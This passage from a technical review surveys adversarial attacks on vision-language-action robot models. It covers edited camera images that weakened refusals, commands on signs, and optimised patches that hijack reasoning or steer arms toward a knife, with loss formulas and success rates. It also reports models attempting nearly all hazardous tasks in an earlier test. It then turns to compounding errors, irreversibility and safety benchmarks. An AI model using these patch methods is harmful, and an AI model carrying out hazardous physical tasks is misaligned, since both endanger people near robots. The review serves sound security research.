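The 97% result shows that these models' refusals depended on the camera images, and that no other check caught the deception. It provides little evidence about the models' willingness to do harm. The instruction in the doll task was to stab the object on the table, which the edited video showed as an apple, and stabbing an apple is harmless. A person who saw only that video would probably have complied too.

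The blurred images are more troubling because they contained nothing false. The models went ahead more than three times as often, even though they had less information about what they were about to stab or pour. Editing the images requires access to the camera feed, but a real lens can get dirty without an attacker.

Even the 27% depends on the set-up. In an earlier Robocurve test with real arms and true images, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted 158 of 160 hazardous tasks that did not involve a doll, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. The two tests used different tasks, and Arab 48 implies that the models in RoboSpoof were told not to do harm, which may explain some of the gap. In the earlier test, Fable completed 34 of the 80 tasks it attempted, and Astra completed 60 of 97.

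### Would the same tricks work on a VLA model?

The earlier Robocurve test included one VLA model, MolmoAct2 from the research institute Ai2. It never refused, and it completed 6 of the 71 tasks it attempted. RoboSpoof measured how tampering weakens refusals, so its main result can't apply to a model that never refuses. An edited image could still make a VLA model handle the wrong object.

The case that the results for commands on signs carry over to VLA models is weak. GPT-4o learned in training to read documents and follow written requests. Robot demonstrations give the task in the instruction field, and probably few or none give it on a note in the scene. OpenVLA-OFT disregarded even its own instruction on LIBERO-Object, so a note on the table would hardly have more effect there. RT-2 might be more susceptible because it kept training on web data, but the sign experiments above did not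 test it or any other VLA model.

False labels seem more likely to work, because writing on an object can change how some vision encoders classify it. SigLIP, which OpenVLA uses, is one of these encoders. A misleading label on a can might therefore send the arm to the wrong can.

Many robots combine a general vision-language model with a VLA model, and a sign could have more effect on these systems. Anthropic has tested general models as supervisors that judge a VLA model's proposed actions. In other systems, a vision-language model writes the next subtask and a VLA model carries it out. If a sign changed the subtask, the VLA model would receive an ordinary instruction with no trace of the attack. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 followed nearly all swapped instructions on LIBERO-Goal in simulation, so they would probably carry out the changed subtask in a similar scene.

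### TRAP: changing the reasoning before the action

Some VLA models produce an intermediate result before they act, known as chain-of-thought reasoning. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, attacked three of them. Only InstructVLA reasons in words, by writing a subtask. GraspVLA outputs a box around the object to be grasped and a grasp position, and MolmoAct outputs depth information and a path drawn through the image. With R for the reasoning, O for the observation and I for the instruction, the process has two steps:

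R ~ P(R | O, I), then a ~ P(a | R, O, I).

The action a depends on the instruction both directly and through the reasoning R. To test which route has more influence, the researchers gave the models the reasoning for one task and the instruction for another. GraspVLA completed the task in the reasoning in 94.2% of simulated rollouts and the task in the instruction in none. In the other two models, the reasoning and the instruction had about equal influence.

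TRAP uses an adversarial patch, which looks like a pattern and contains no command to read. The attacker has white-box access and optimises the patch so that the model produces the reasoning R* for a chosen task:

L = −Σₜ log P(r*ₜ | r*₍<t₎, Õ, I) + λ · L_action.

Õ is the observation with the patch, r*ₜ is the t-th token of R*, and L_action measures the distance from the attacker's intended movement. If the user asks for a carrot and the attacker wants a knife, the first term pushes GraspVLA to draw its box around the knife, which makes this a grounding attack in the strict sense.

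The table gives the share of simulated rollouts in which the robot completed the attacker's task, which the simulators checked by physical contact.

| What the patch targets | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Action only | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| Reasoning only | 49.5% | 4.0% | 69.0% | 40.9% |
| Reasoning and action | 48.1% | 33.7% | 75.8% | 52.5% |

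For MolmoAct and GraspVLA, changing the reasoning was nearly enough to redirect the arm. With the reasoning-only patch, InstructVLA also wrote the attacker's subtask, but its movements often became repetitive, so a readable plan does not reliably predict what the arm will do.

The patches worked about as well with new arrangements of objects, succeeding 51.6% of the time on average. Paraphrasing the user's instruction weakened them more on InstructVLA, the model that reasons in words. On one task, it lowered their success rate from 67.4% to 25.1% for InstructVLA but only from 72.0% to 70.6% for MolmoAct. Patches were also less effective when moved to a closely related version of the same model, with success falling from 48.1% to 18.4% for MolmoAct and from 33.1% to 9.2% for InstructVLA.

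Huang and colleagues then printed patches for a real arm running GraspVLA, after measuring how the camera rendered their shape and colours. The user asked for a carrot, and the attacker's target was a knife. With the patch flat on the table, the reasoning changed at least once in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 5. This may be partly because the model reasons again as the arm moves. If a patch had an independent 90% chance of working at each of ten steps, it would work at all ten only 35% of the time.

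In a second test, the patch was a tablecloth under the objects. The robot picked up the knife in 19 of 50 trials, and in 17 of 50 with a smoother pattern that looked more like an ordinary picture. The paper gives no count for a plain tablecloth. In simulation, GraspVLA went for the attacker's object in only 0.3% of rollouts with a noise patch, so chance probably explains few of the successes on the real robot.

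## Do attacks work without access to the model, and without looking like attacks?

The TRAP patches that steered GraspVLA toward a knife were made using the model's weights, as were most of the patches that made OpenVLA fail in nearly every simulated rollout. Anyone can download OpenVLA or π0.5, but a company that fine-tunes one of them for its own robots may keep the result private. An outsider would then have only part of the model, its outputs, or a related model to work with. Any patch in view can cause some failures, so a fair test again compares the attack with a patch that wasn't designed as an attack.

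### The model, but only the start of the task

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker's knowledge of the task rather than of the model. The attacker can read the model's internals but has seen only the first 10 to 40 images of a rollout. The attack puts the patch where the instruction's words receive the strongest response in the image. It then optimises the patch to draw attention away from the named objects and to bend the arm's path as sharply as possible.

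In simulation, OpenVLA failed in 58.7% of rollouts when the attacker had seen 10 images and in 81.0% when the attacker had seen 30. Because the patch goes where the model attends most, it may cause failures just by covering the object the robot needs, and the study did not test a harmless patch in the same place to rule this out. The failure rates may also not be comparable with those of other studies. With an older patch tested for comparison, OpenVLA failed only 12.0% of the time on LIBERO-Long, where it fails 46.3% of the time without any patch.

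The test on a real ROKAE arm is stronger evidence. The researchers printed the patch on an 18 cm square, mounted it facing the overhead camera and ran 50 trials per condition. The success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. An ordinary sheet of that size might have caused part of the drop, but probably not most of it.

An attacker could hardly use this method during the task it targets, because computing the patch took about 50 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. At OpenVLA's six actions a second, LIBERO's step limits allow 37 to 87 seconds per task, so a short task would be nearly over before printing began. The method is better suited to a robot that repeats the same task, but an attacker who can watch such a robot can probably watch a full repetition.

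### Only the vision encoders

EDPA, the attack in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, needs the weights of the victim's encoders but not those of its language model or action module. It pushes the features of the patched image away from those of the original image. It also changes the similarity between image patches and words, using the same formula as VLA-Fool's misalignment loss.

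The researchers built some patches using the victim model's own encoders and others using the encoders of its base model, the version before fine-tuning for LIBERO. The table gives failure rates in simulation, averaged over the four suites. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 have a second camera, and the researchers applied a separate patch to each camera's image.

| Model | No patch | Random noise | EDPA, victim's encoders | EDPA, base model's encoders |
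|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% | 75.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 29.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% | 23.9% |

The last column describes a more plausible attacker, because someone who has stolen a private model's encoders has probably stolen the rest of it too. In that column, the attack's advantage over noise shrinks to 28 percentage points for OpenVLA, 15 for OpenVLA-OFT and less than 5 for π0. Fine-tuning seems to change the models enough to weaken the attack. Unfamiliar tasks are less of an obstacle, since patches built only on images from LIBERO-Spatial still made OpenVLA fail every rollout on the other three suites.

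The EDPA experiments also tested whether disrupting the match between image and words makes a patch stronger. They varied the weight given to two aims, disrupting that match and changing the image features. Every mixture worked on OpenVLA, and the differences between mixtures were small on OpenVLA-OFT. On π0, patches did more damage as weight shifted from disrupting the match to changing the image features.

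### Only the robot's actions

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes DURA, an attack that does not require the model's weights and produces patches that look like ordinary pictures. The attacker sends images and instructions to the model and observes the actions it returns.

DURA uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into plausible pictures in small steps. The software takes an ordinary picture, converts it into the generator's internal representation and adds some noise, which the generator then removes step by step. After each step, the software adjusts the result slightly to serve the attack:

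z = u − s · g.

Here u is the representation after the generator's step, g is the direction in which the attacker's loss rises, and s is the size of the adjustment. The loss is the distance between the robot's action and one the attacker has chosen, such as not moving. The generator takes another step after every adjustment, which makes the picture plausible again. The software also mixes in some of the original picture to keep the patch from drifting too far from it.

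With white-box access, g is an ordinary gradient. Without it, DURA tries K random variations of the picture and estimates the direction from the results:

g ≈ (c/K) · Σₖ (Lₖ − b) · εₖ,

where εₖ is a random variation, Lₖ is the loss it produces, b is a reference level and c is a positive constant for that step. Suppose the picture can vary along only one dimension. A variation of +1 gives a loss of 0.8, a variation of −1 gives 0.4, and b is 0.6. The sum is 0.2 × 1 + (−0.2) × (−1) = 0.4, so g is positive, and subtracting it moves the picture toward the variation with the lower loss.

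The table gives mean failure rates in LIBERO. The harmless picture is an ordinary, unoptimised image. The pixel search uses the same number of queries to find a chosen-action patch, but without a diffusion model.

| Patch | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Harmless picture | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| Pixel search, queries only | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| DURA, queries only | 86.0% | 100% |
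| DURA, white-box | 100% | 100% |

The pixel search did little better than the harmless picture on OpenVLA, so the diffusion model makes the search more effective as well as making the patch less conspicuous. DURA's margin over the harmless picture varies between suites, though. On LIBERO-Long, the harmless picture already made OpenVLA fail in 67% of rollouts, and DURA with queries raised this to 80%.

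With a patch built from queries, OpenVLA's actions matched those the attacker had chosen in 67.3% of steps, compared with 25.0% without a patch. This comparison does not include a harmless picture, which might also make the arm hesitate.

Each patch took 100 updates of 2,048 queries, or 204,800 queries. OpenVLA would take about nine and a half hours to process them at six predictions a second. If each query means testing a candidate picture on a batch of 16 images, the size used in the timing tests, OpenVLA would take more than six days. With 128 queries per update, the failure rate was 49%. This figure probably comes from LIBERO-Spatial alone, where the failure rate with the harmless picture was 27%.

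For this attack, the attacker has to submit edited images and read back exact actions, so watching a robot at work is not enough. A hosted model might allow this, but a customer's fine-tuned robot could behave differently from the hosted version, and the provider could notice hundreds of thousands of nearly identical requests. An attacker who owns the same commercial robot as the victim would be in a better position.

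A patch also has to be large enough to work, which makes it harder to hide. With white-box access, DURA had only a modest effect when the patch covered 1% of the image or less. The failure rate rose to 77% at 2% coverage and 99% at 5%. Patches built from queries might need to be larger.

Han and colleagues judged appearance with six automatic measures, such as the smoothness of the patch and the visibility of its edge. DURA's patches were closer to the unpatched scene than those of three older attacks, but the measures don't show whether a person would notice a new picture on the worktop. Someone who did notice it would have less reason to suspect it than a square of coloured noise.

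The test on a real Franka arm was only a demonstration, in which the arm had to put a slice of bread in a basket. It stopped when the printed patch came into view, resumed when the patch was gone and stopped again when it returned. That sequence makes a coincidence unlikely, but the paper doesn't report the number of trials or any comparison with a harmless picture, which might also have stopped the arm.

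### A patterned ball

An attack can also take the form of an object. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, optimised the surface of a ball with a radius of 3 cm against π0 and RDT, a robot model that generates actions by diffusion. They used only the models' outputs. At each step, the software changes every pixel of the texture P slightly up or down at random, giving a change Δ, then runs the task with that change and with its opposite:

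slope = [L(P + cΔ) − L(P − cΔ)] / 2c.

If the first version gives a loss of 0.7 and the second 0.5, with c = 0.01, the slope is 0.2/0.02 = 10, and the texture moves toward the second version. Two attempts at the task are enough for one update, regardless of the number of pixels in the texture.

In RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, the ball lowered the average success rate across 13 tasks by 32.3 percentage points for RDT and 39.9 for π0 on an uncluttered table. With clutter and changing light, the drops were 31.2 and 33.8 points, and both models almost never succeeded. When only one camera could see the ball, the drops were about half as large.

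The study does not test a plain ball, so its results do not show how much the printed pattern contributed. Even a plain ball can hide an object or get in the arm's way.

On a real two-armed robot, success fell by 25.6 percentage points for RDT and 31.8 for π0 across five tasks. In all ten combinations of model and task, the real drop was between 79% and 84% of the simulated one. This range is surprisingly narrow, because even with 100 trials per condition, chance alone would typically shift each ratio by 13 to 26 percentage points. The real-robot results should be replicated before anyone relies on them.

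The optimisation took 500 updates for each of the 26 combinations of model and task, or about 26,000 attempts. An attacker could feasibly make that many attempts by running the model in a simulator, but not on somebody else's robot.

### Why a patch can work on another model

Transfer attacks don't query the target model. They can work because developers rarely train a VLA model from scratch. OpenVLA and UniVLA are built on the vision-language model Prismatic-7B, and the π models are built on PaliGemma. Robot data are scarce compared with the data used to train these base models, so a VLA model may keep much of the way its base model represents images, along with the base model's weaknesses.

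Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, looked for this overlap directly. They fitted a linear map from the image features of one model, the surrogate on which the attacker builds the patch, to those of a target model. The map explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features. If such a map exists, then

‖change in target‖ ≥ σ · ‖change in surrogate‖ − ε,

where σ is the least that the map stretches any direction and ε limits the part that the map doesn't capture. Suppose a patch shifts the surrogate's features by 4, σ is 0.5 and ε is 0.5. The target's features must then shift by at least 1.5. If σ is only 0.1, the bound is −0.1, which guarantees nothing. A map that leaves a third of the variation unexplained may well have a σ near zero in some directions, so the inequality is a reason to expect transfer but not a proof of it. A shift in features also need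 not make the robot fail.

UPA-RFAS mainly pushes the surrogate's image features as far as possible from their normal values. Before each round of updates, it adds a faint change to the image that counteracts the patch. This forces the patch to rely on features that are hard to protect, which other models are more likely to share. Two further terms draw the surrogate's attention to the patch and make the patch's features resemble words such as "put" or "left" instead of the instruction.

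A patch built on the LIBERO-Long copy of OpenVLA cut the success rate of an OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four suites from 98.25% to 5.75% in simulation. A patch built on the general-purpose OpenVLA with real images from BridgeData V2 cut it to 40.25%. The largest-error patch transferred less well, leaving success rates of 41.25% and 65.0%. OpenVLA-OFT models trained on one suite each were less affected, with success rates of 43.5% and 61.5% under UPA-RFAS. The comparison includes no random-noise patches, but those in the EDPA study made OpenVLA-OFT fail only 14.3% of the time, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

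Nearly all of the attack's strength comes from changing the features. Removing the feature terms raised the single-suite models' average task success rate from 61.5% to 85.75%, while removing the term that creates a mismatch with the instruction raised it only to 63.5%, a difference of eight rollouts in 400. Surprisingly, keeping that term but giving it only action words or only direction words weakened the attack more than removing it, with success rates of 71.25% and 75.0%. Results may therefore vary considerably from one optimised patch to the next.

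OpenVLA-OFT is closely related to the surrogate model, and UPA-RFAS does much worse on models outside that family. In Han and colleagues' comparison, the attack made π0-FAST fail in 26.0% of rollouts, barely more than the 20.8% caused by a harmless picture. The two results would fit together if transfer depends on the models having a shared origin.

### A patch that poses as the robot's arm

In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that many optimised patches look like robot arms. From this, they argue that a VLA model has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, whatever form its actions take. A model that mistakes the patch for its arm would plan from the wrong starting point. If the gripper is 10 cm to the left of a cup and the patch is 10 cm to the right, the model would move the arm left, away from the cup.

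The attack has two parts. The first makes the features of the patched image differ from those of the unpatched image, especially where the model attends most. The second makes the patch look like a robot arm to the model. Its target alternates between words such as "robot" and "claw" and the average features of the real arm.

Fu and colleagues built the patch on the general-purpose OpenVLA with real images and tested it in simulation. Their main result is a mean failure rate of 63.68% over 12 victim models, made up of three architectures with four copies each, one per LIBERO suite. The table lists them separately.

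| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 31.9% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| Picture of a robot arm | 50.1% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| VLA-Hijack | 99.8% | 73.5% | 17.8% |

The mean over the 12 victims obscures large differences between models. The four OpenVLA victims are fine-tuned versions of the surrogate, so the transfer to UniVLA is more impressive, although it ranges from 17.8% on Goal to 100% on Object. CronusVLA, which uses several successive images and outputs continuous actions, was hardly affected.

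The picture of an arm comes closest here to an attack that requires no knowledge of the model. It raised OpenVLA's failures well above the level caused by noise but had little effect on the other two models. This supports the idea that OpenVLA relies on arm-like shapes, but not that all VLA models rely on them in the same way.

Removing the first part of the attack eliminated most of its effect. Fu and colleagues conclude that the patch has to hide the real arm before it can take the arm's place. But this part of the loss covers the whole image, and the regions with the most attention include the target object as well as the arm. The patch may instead succeed by generally corrupting the image features, as EDPA and UPA-RFAS do, while the false arm adds to the damage. Checking whether the robot's movements are off by the distance between the arm and the patch would test the proposed mechanism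 directly.

### Only the vision-language ancestor

*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* gives the attacker no access to the robot model, only the public vision-language model the target was built from and some images with instructions. One part of the attack corrupts the image features that the public model, Prismatic-7B, passes to its language model. The other part measures how closely the vector at each image position in an intermediate layer matches words from the instruction, such as "bowl", and uses the patch to lower those matches.

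The table shows success rates in simulation. The patch covers 5% of the image and is placed at random, and each figure for the attack is an average over five patches.

| Patch | OpenVLA, Spatial | OpenVLA, Long | OpenVLA, mean | UniVLA, Spatial | UniVLA, Long | UniVLA, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 49.4% | 68.8% | 88.8% | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| Random noise | 66.2% | 21.5% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 54.2% | 67.6% |
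| Built on Prismatic-7B | 39.0% | 13.2% | 33.2% | 42.0% | 23.6% | 46.0% |

More than half of OpenVLA's total drop comes from having any patch in view. The remaining 16 or so percentage points come from the optimisation, which is still notable for an attacker who has never had access to a robot model. Replacing the LIBERO images with real ones from BridgeData V2 hardly changed the result.

The paper argues that the attack is strongest on tasks that require precise grounding, because it lowers OpenVLA's success rate by 27.2 points more than noise does on Spatial, but by only 8.3 points more on Long. But few rollouts on Long succeed with a noise patch, so the attack has fewer successes to remove. As a share of those successes, it removed 41% on Spatial and 39% on Long. On UniVLA it removed 41% on Spatial and 56% on Long, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The part of the attack that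 targets the instruction's words lowered OpenVLA's mean success only from 35.5% to 33.2%.

The choice of ancestor matters much more. OpenVLA's success rate was 43.8% under patches built on LLaVA-1.5, which shares OpenVLA's Llama 2 language model but not its vision encoders. Under patches built on PaliGemma, it was 48.7%, the same as with noise, although PaliGemma and OpenVLA both use a version of SigLIP. Using the same kind of encoder is evidently not enough for a patch to transfer if the models were developed separately.

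Even a patch built on PaliGemma, π0.5's ancestor, barely lowered π0.5's success rate, which was 93.6% with the patch and 94.6% with noise. The paper attributes this to π0.5's training, which changed much of what it inherited, and to its flow-matching steps, which smooth out disturbances. The second reason is doubtful, because Tae and Lee found that an early error in π0's flow matching grows about threefold, and their white-box patch defeated both π0 and π0.5. The first fits better with EDPA's poor transfer from π0's base model to its fine-tuned version. But shared ancestry does not fully explain which patches transfer, since the largest-error patch built on OpenVLA, from an unrelated family, lowered π0.5's success rate to between 82.9% and 87.7%, more than any patch built on PaliGemma did.

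An attacker who uses a public relative or ancestor of the robot's model needs less than any of the others, only a printer, a graphics card and a correct guess about the model's origins, which developers often publish. The attack is plausible against a robot whose model stays close to OpenVLA, but so far it has been weak against the π family. If the model's ancestor is secret, the attacker has no obvious place to start.

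### How much harm does a harmless patch do?

Five studies placed a harmless patch in front of OpenVLA in LIBERO, and their failure rates differ by more than 20 percentage points.

| Study | Harmless patch | No patch | Harmless patch in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patch study (2024) | Noise | 23.5% | 28.3% |
| Fu and colleagues | Noise | 25.6% | 31.9% |
| Han and colleagues | Ordinary picture | 23.5% | 39.5% |
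| *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense* | Noise | 25.3% | 46.7% |
| *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks* | Noise | 31.3% | 51.0% |

Patch position probably explains much of the spread. The original study kept its patches away from the robot and the objects, while the ancestor study placed them at random, so they sometimes covered what the robot needed to see. A 50% failure rate would therefore be strong evidence of an attack in the original study but no evidence of one in the ancestor study.

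Studies also disagree about how well the same attack works. In the original study, a largest-error patch built from BridgeData V2 images made OpenVLA fail in every LIBERO rollout. When Fu and colleagues rebuilt that patch as a comparison for VLA-Hijack, the mean failure rate was only 36%. Differences in patch placement or optimisation length could explain the gap. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own attack than an older one, so the large improvements reported for new attacks may partly reflect weak versions of the old ones.

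## When does a grounding error become harm that cannot be undone?

A failure rate does not distinguish between a robot that stops short of a bowl and one that knocks it to the floor. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *HazardArena* that failures of VLA models can have physical, immediate consequences that are difficult to reverse. A mistake in combining image and instruction causes irreversible harm only if the robot acts on it, the movement continues long enough to do damage, and nobody can undo the result.

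### From the model's output to the motors

OpenVLA outputs each command as seven action tokens, which the robot's controller turns into joint movements. Neither step produces text naming the object the arm is heading for, so a person watching has to guess the target from the motion.

Designers can have a model write out its next subtask before it acts. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a model that first predicts a subtask as text, then generates movements with that text as part of its input. A person or another program could compare the subtask with the user's request before the arm moves. This check would catch a subtask that names the wrong object, but not a wrong movement that follows a correct subtask. In the TRAP experiments, InstructVLA's written subtask often did not match what its arm did.

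The range of OpenVLA's bins also limits how large a movement a single command can produce, because it excludes the most extreme movements in the training data. An altered image can therefore make the model output a movement in the wrong direction or at the wrong moment, but not one much larger than people demonstrated.

### How long the robot moves without a new image

A robot that carries out a whole 50-action chunk at 50 actions a second moves for one second without using a new image. OpenVLA uses a new image for each of its roughly six actions a second, so it goes about 0.17 seconds between images. A gripper moving at 20 cm a second would travel 20 cm in the first case and a little over 3 cm in the second.

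Taking a new image before every step doesn't guarantee a short interval between images, though. The largest RT-2 model did this only one to three times a second, so at its slowest the interval was as long as for a robot carrying out the full chunk.

Many robots discard part of each chunk of planned actions. The humanoid model in *ζ0* (2026) plans 50 actions but executes a window of 30, and a new plan takes over after about 0.48 seconds. Computing the plan takes 0.21 seconds, so the image it is based on is already 0.21 seconds old when the first new action is ready. By contrast, π0.5 in *RoboQuest* (2026) executes all 20 actions of its chunk at 20 actions per second in simulation, so one second passes between the images it plans from.

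*SilentDrift* (2026), a study of backdoors, gives the example of a 1 mm drift per step within an action chunk, which adds up to 5 cm over 50 steps before the robot can use a new image to correct it. Any constant error in a chunk of relative movements adds up the same way, whether or not a backdoor caused it.

Shorter intervals between images do not always improve task success. *When to Switch* (2026) tests a method for running longer chunks of actions on π0.5 in the simulated benchmark VLABench. Success was 30.5% with 5 actions between images, 34.4% with 10 and 33.0% with 20. At 40 it fell slightly below the unmodified model's 24.6%, probably because of drift. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) keeps long chunks but replans early when the current plan no longer seems reliable. This kind of check is suited to catching an arm that has gone off course, but it would probably miss one that is smoothly approaching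 the wrong object.

### When small errors add up

Even an error of one OpenVLA bin per step, about 0.007 normalised units, adds up to 1.4 units over 200 steps if its direction never changes, but about 0.1 if it varies at random. If one unit is a shift of 2 cm, the first total is 2.8 cm, enough to miss a handle, and the second is 2 mm. Wang and colleagues also note that errors on one axis tend to grow during a rollout.

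The total of 1.4 assumes that nothing corrects the drift. Suppose instead that the model looks before each step and removes a tenth of its position error x:

x(t + 1) = 0.9 · x(t) + 0.007.

The error stops growing when correction removes as much as the bias adds, at 0.007/0.1 = 0.07 units. This is 1.4 mm, a twentieth of the uncorrected drift. A constant bias is therefore dangerous mainly when the robot acts without visual feedback or when the images it uses for correction are also corrupted.

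After a grounding error, visual feedback can guide the robot to the wrong object instead of correcting the mistake. If the model has linked the word "cup" to a knife beside the cup, each new image helps the arm reach the knife more accurately.

The classical result on accumulating mistakes comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a policy learned from demonstrations makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations the demonstrator encountered, and each bad step costs at most 1. Over T steps, the extra cost is then at most

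ε · T².

One factor of T in the bound εT² counts the steps at which the robot could make its first mistake. The other counts the steps that could go wrong afterward, because that mistake can take the robot into a situation missing from the demonstrations. With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, the bound is 40 bad steps, whereas a robot that recovered at once from every mistake would be expected to make only 0.2. Doubling the length of the task raises the bound to 160 and the expected number with immediate recovery to 0.4.

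The bound applies to policies trained only on recorded demonstrations, and it is an upper limit, so a policy may make fewer errors. Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to train over several rounds in which the policy itself acts, so that training also covers the situations its mistakes lead to. The bound is of little use for analyzing attacks, because a patch in every image changes the inputs on which ε was measured. Once the policy errs in more than 1 of 200 steps, the bound exceeds the 200 steps of the task, so even an error at every step would fall within it.

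According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors compound mildly when states and actions come from a finite set but can grow exponentially in continuous control. OpenVLA falls in the continuous category even though it outputs discrete action tokens, because the positions of the arm and the objects still vary continuously.

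*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a worst case of 2^H over H steps, so the error doubles at every step. With chunks of k actions, the worst case grows roughly as (k + 1)^(H/k), or about 27% per step for k = 10. Chunking leaves the robot without new images for longer, but it also keeps the model from reacting to each of its own small errors. A real arm has a limited reach, so exponential growth can't last long.

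### What cannot be undone

A change is irreversible if no sequence of available actions leads back to the earlier state. If R(s′) is the set of states the robot can reach from s′, the change from s to s′ is irreversible when s is not in R(s′). This definition needs some tolerance, since a bowl that ends up a millimetre from where it stood is effectively restored. Irreversibility also depends on who can act: a person with a cloth can mop up water that a one-armed robot may be unable to remove.

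| Event | Can the robot restore the earlier state? | Does freezing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed grasp | Usually, by opening the gripper and trying again | Yes, if the object is stable |
| Spill | Rarely; a person can wipe a table but may not save a laptop | Before the container tilts; in mid-pour the liquid keeps running |
| Cut | No | Before contact; afterwards the blade stays where it is |
| Collision | It can push a cup back, but not mend a glass or an injury | If the arm can stop before contact; afterwards it may keep pressing |

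HazardArena calls the last moment before such an event "commit". A robot reaches it when its gripper, or the object it carries, enters a region where continuing the motion will cause the harm, such as the space just above a pet's bowl or around a socket. Chen and colleagues try to stop the robot before that point because intervening later can be physically unstable.

An attack that freezes the robot can be harmless or dangerous depending on when it takes effect. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes the effect of FreezeVLA as total operational paralysis. Paralysis above an empty table only delays the task, but it can be dangerous when a robot is pouring hot water or when a humanoid has to keep moving to stay upright.

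### Stopping halfway through a task

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, measured what happens when a robot must abandon a task it has already begun. They trained versions of OpenVLA-OFT to stop performing one LIBERO task while keeping the others. In each test, the original model started the prohibited task and the retrained version took over, either ten steps after the gripper began to close or halfway between that point and the end of the task.

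Some versions never turned on a stove when they started from the normal position but did so nearly every time when they took over partway through the task. The next table shows how often the robot still completed the prohibited task and how often something fell or the robot dropped an object, averaged over three simulated LIBERO suites.

| What the retraining teaches | Prohibited task completed | Physical incident |
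|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| To avoid the demonstrated actions | 11.7% | 27.5% |
| To return to the home position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| To hold still and keep the gripper as it is | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Training the model away from the demonstrated actions prevented most completions but more than doubled the number of incidents. In two of the suites, the object in the gripper ended up an average of 72 cm from its position at the handover, compared with 3 cm for the model that had learned to hold still. If we judged safety only by whether the robot completed the prohibited task, the second and third rows would look equally safe.

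Liu and colleagues included only tasks in which a scripted hold caused no incident, so the zero in the last row shows that the model learned to hold still, but not that holding still is generally safe. They add that an unstable object, or contact that has already begun, may call for a controlled movement such as setting the object down. How a stop is implemented also matters, because the stop command in HazardArena's safety filter can include opening the gripper, which would drop a bottle the robot was holding.

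### Tasks that succeed unsafely

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked ordinary rollouts for unsafe events without changing the tasks or attacking the models. A rollout counts as unsafe if it breaks any limit that applies to the task. The main limits are a contact force of 200 newtons, a 5 mm displacement of an object that isn't part of the task, and a 15° tilt of a carried object. The robot also must not hit itself.

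The table shows results for a few of the 18 models tested on LIBERO, with 800 simulated rollouts each. The last column is calculated from the other figures in the paper.

| Model | Success | Unsafe rollouts | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 69.4% | 22.6% | 15.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.2% | 28.0% | 25.5% |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.8% | 19.9% | 18.5% |

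Among the fifteen models with success rates above 90%, 18% to 28% of rollouts were unsafe. In RoboCasa-365, a larger version of the kitchen simulator, nine models broke a limit in 38% to 56% of their successful rollouts. The most successful of them, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 81.9% of its tasks, but only half of its rollouts were safe.

Most of these violations do not cause irreversible harm. For example, a bowl pushed 6 mm is easy to push back. When Fan and colleagues relaxed all the limits together, to 500 newtons, 50 mm, 30° and twice the original joint torque, the share of unsafe rollouts fell from 21.9% to 5.1% on LIBERO and from 50.9% to 18.2% on RoboCasa-365. Some tasks may also require firm contact. In one task that involved taking an object out of a drawer, every successful rollout by every model exceeded a limit.

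The force limit comes from a technical specification for robots that work beside people, but no people appear in these scenes, and the simulator's contact forces may be inaccurate. In tests on a small real arm, the researchers checked video for two kinds of violation and judged 4 of 26 successful rollouts unsafe. With so few trials, the true share could be from about 6% to 34%.

In a typical LIBERO rollout that exceeded the force limit, the longest period above it lasted one control step, or 0.05 seconds. In RoboCasa-365, it lasted four steps. A robot that takes a new image once a second could miss the whole event between images. Tilts and displacements lasted one to three seconds or longer, which leaves more time to react.

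*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) reports that 58% of failed rollouts were unsafe, compared with 22% of successful ones. An attack that makes tasks fail might therefore also cause more safety violations, although hard tasks could explain both the failures and the violations. The paper also reports that weaker models fail more dangerously, and that changes to the scene or the image reduce safety far more than changes in wording.

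### When the task itself is the hazard

HazardArena tests a different kind of danger, in which the robot does exactly what it was told. Each hazardous task has a safe twin that needs nearly the same movements. For example, the safe task might be handing a baby a toy, and the hazardous one handing the baby a knife. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four models on safe tasks only. As the models improved at those, they also improved at the hazardous twins. By the end of training, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the hazardous ones in simulation.

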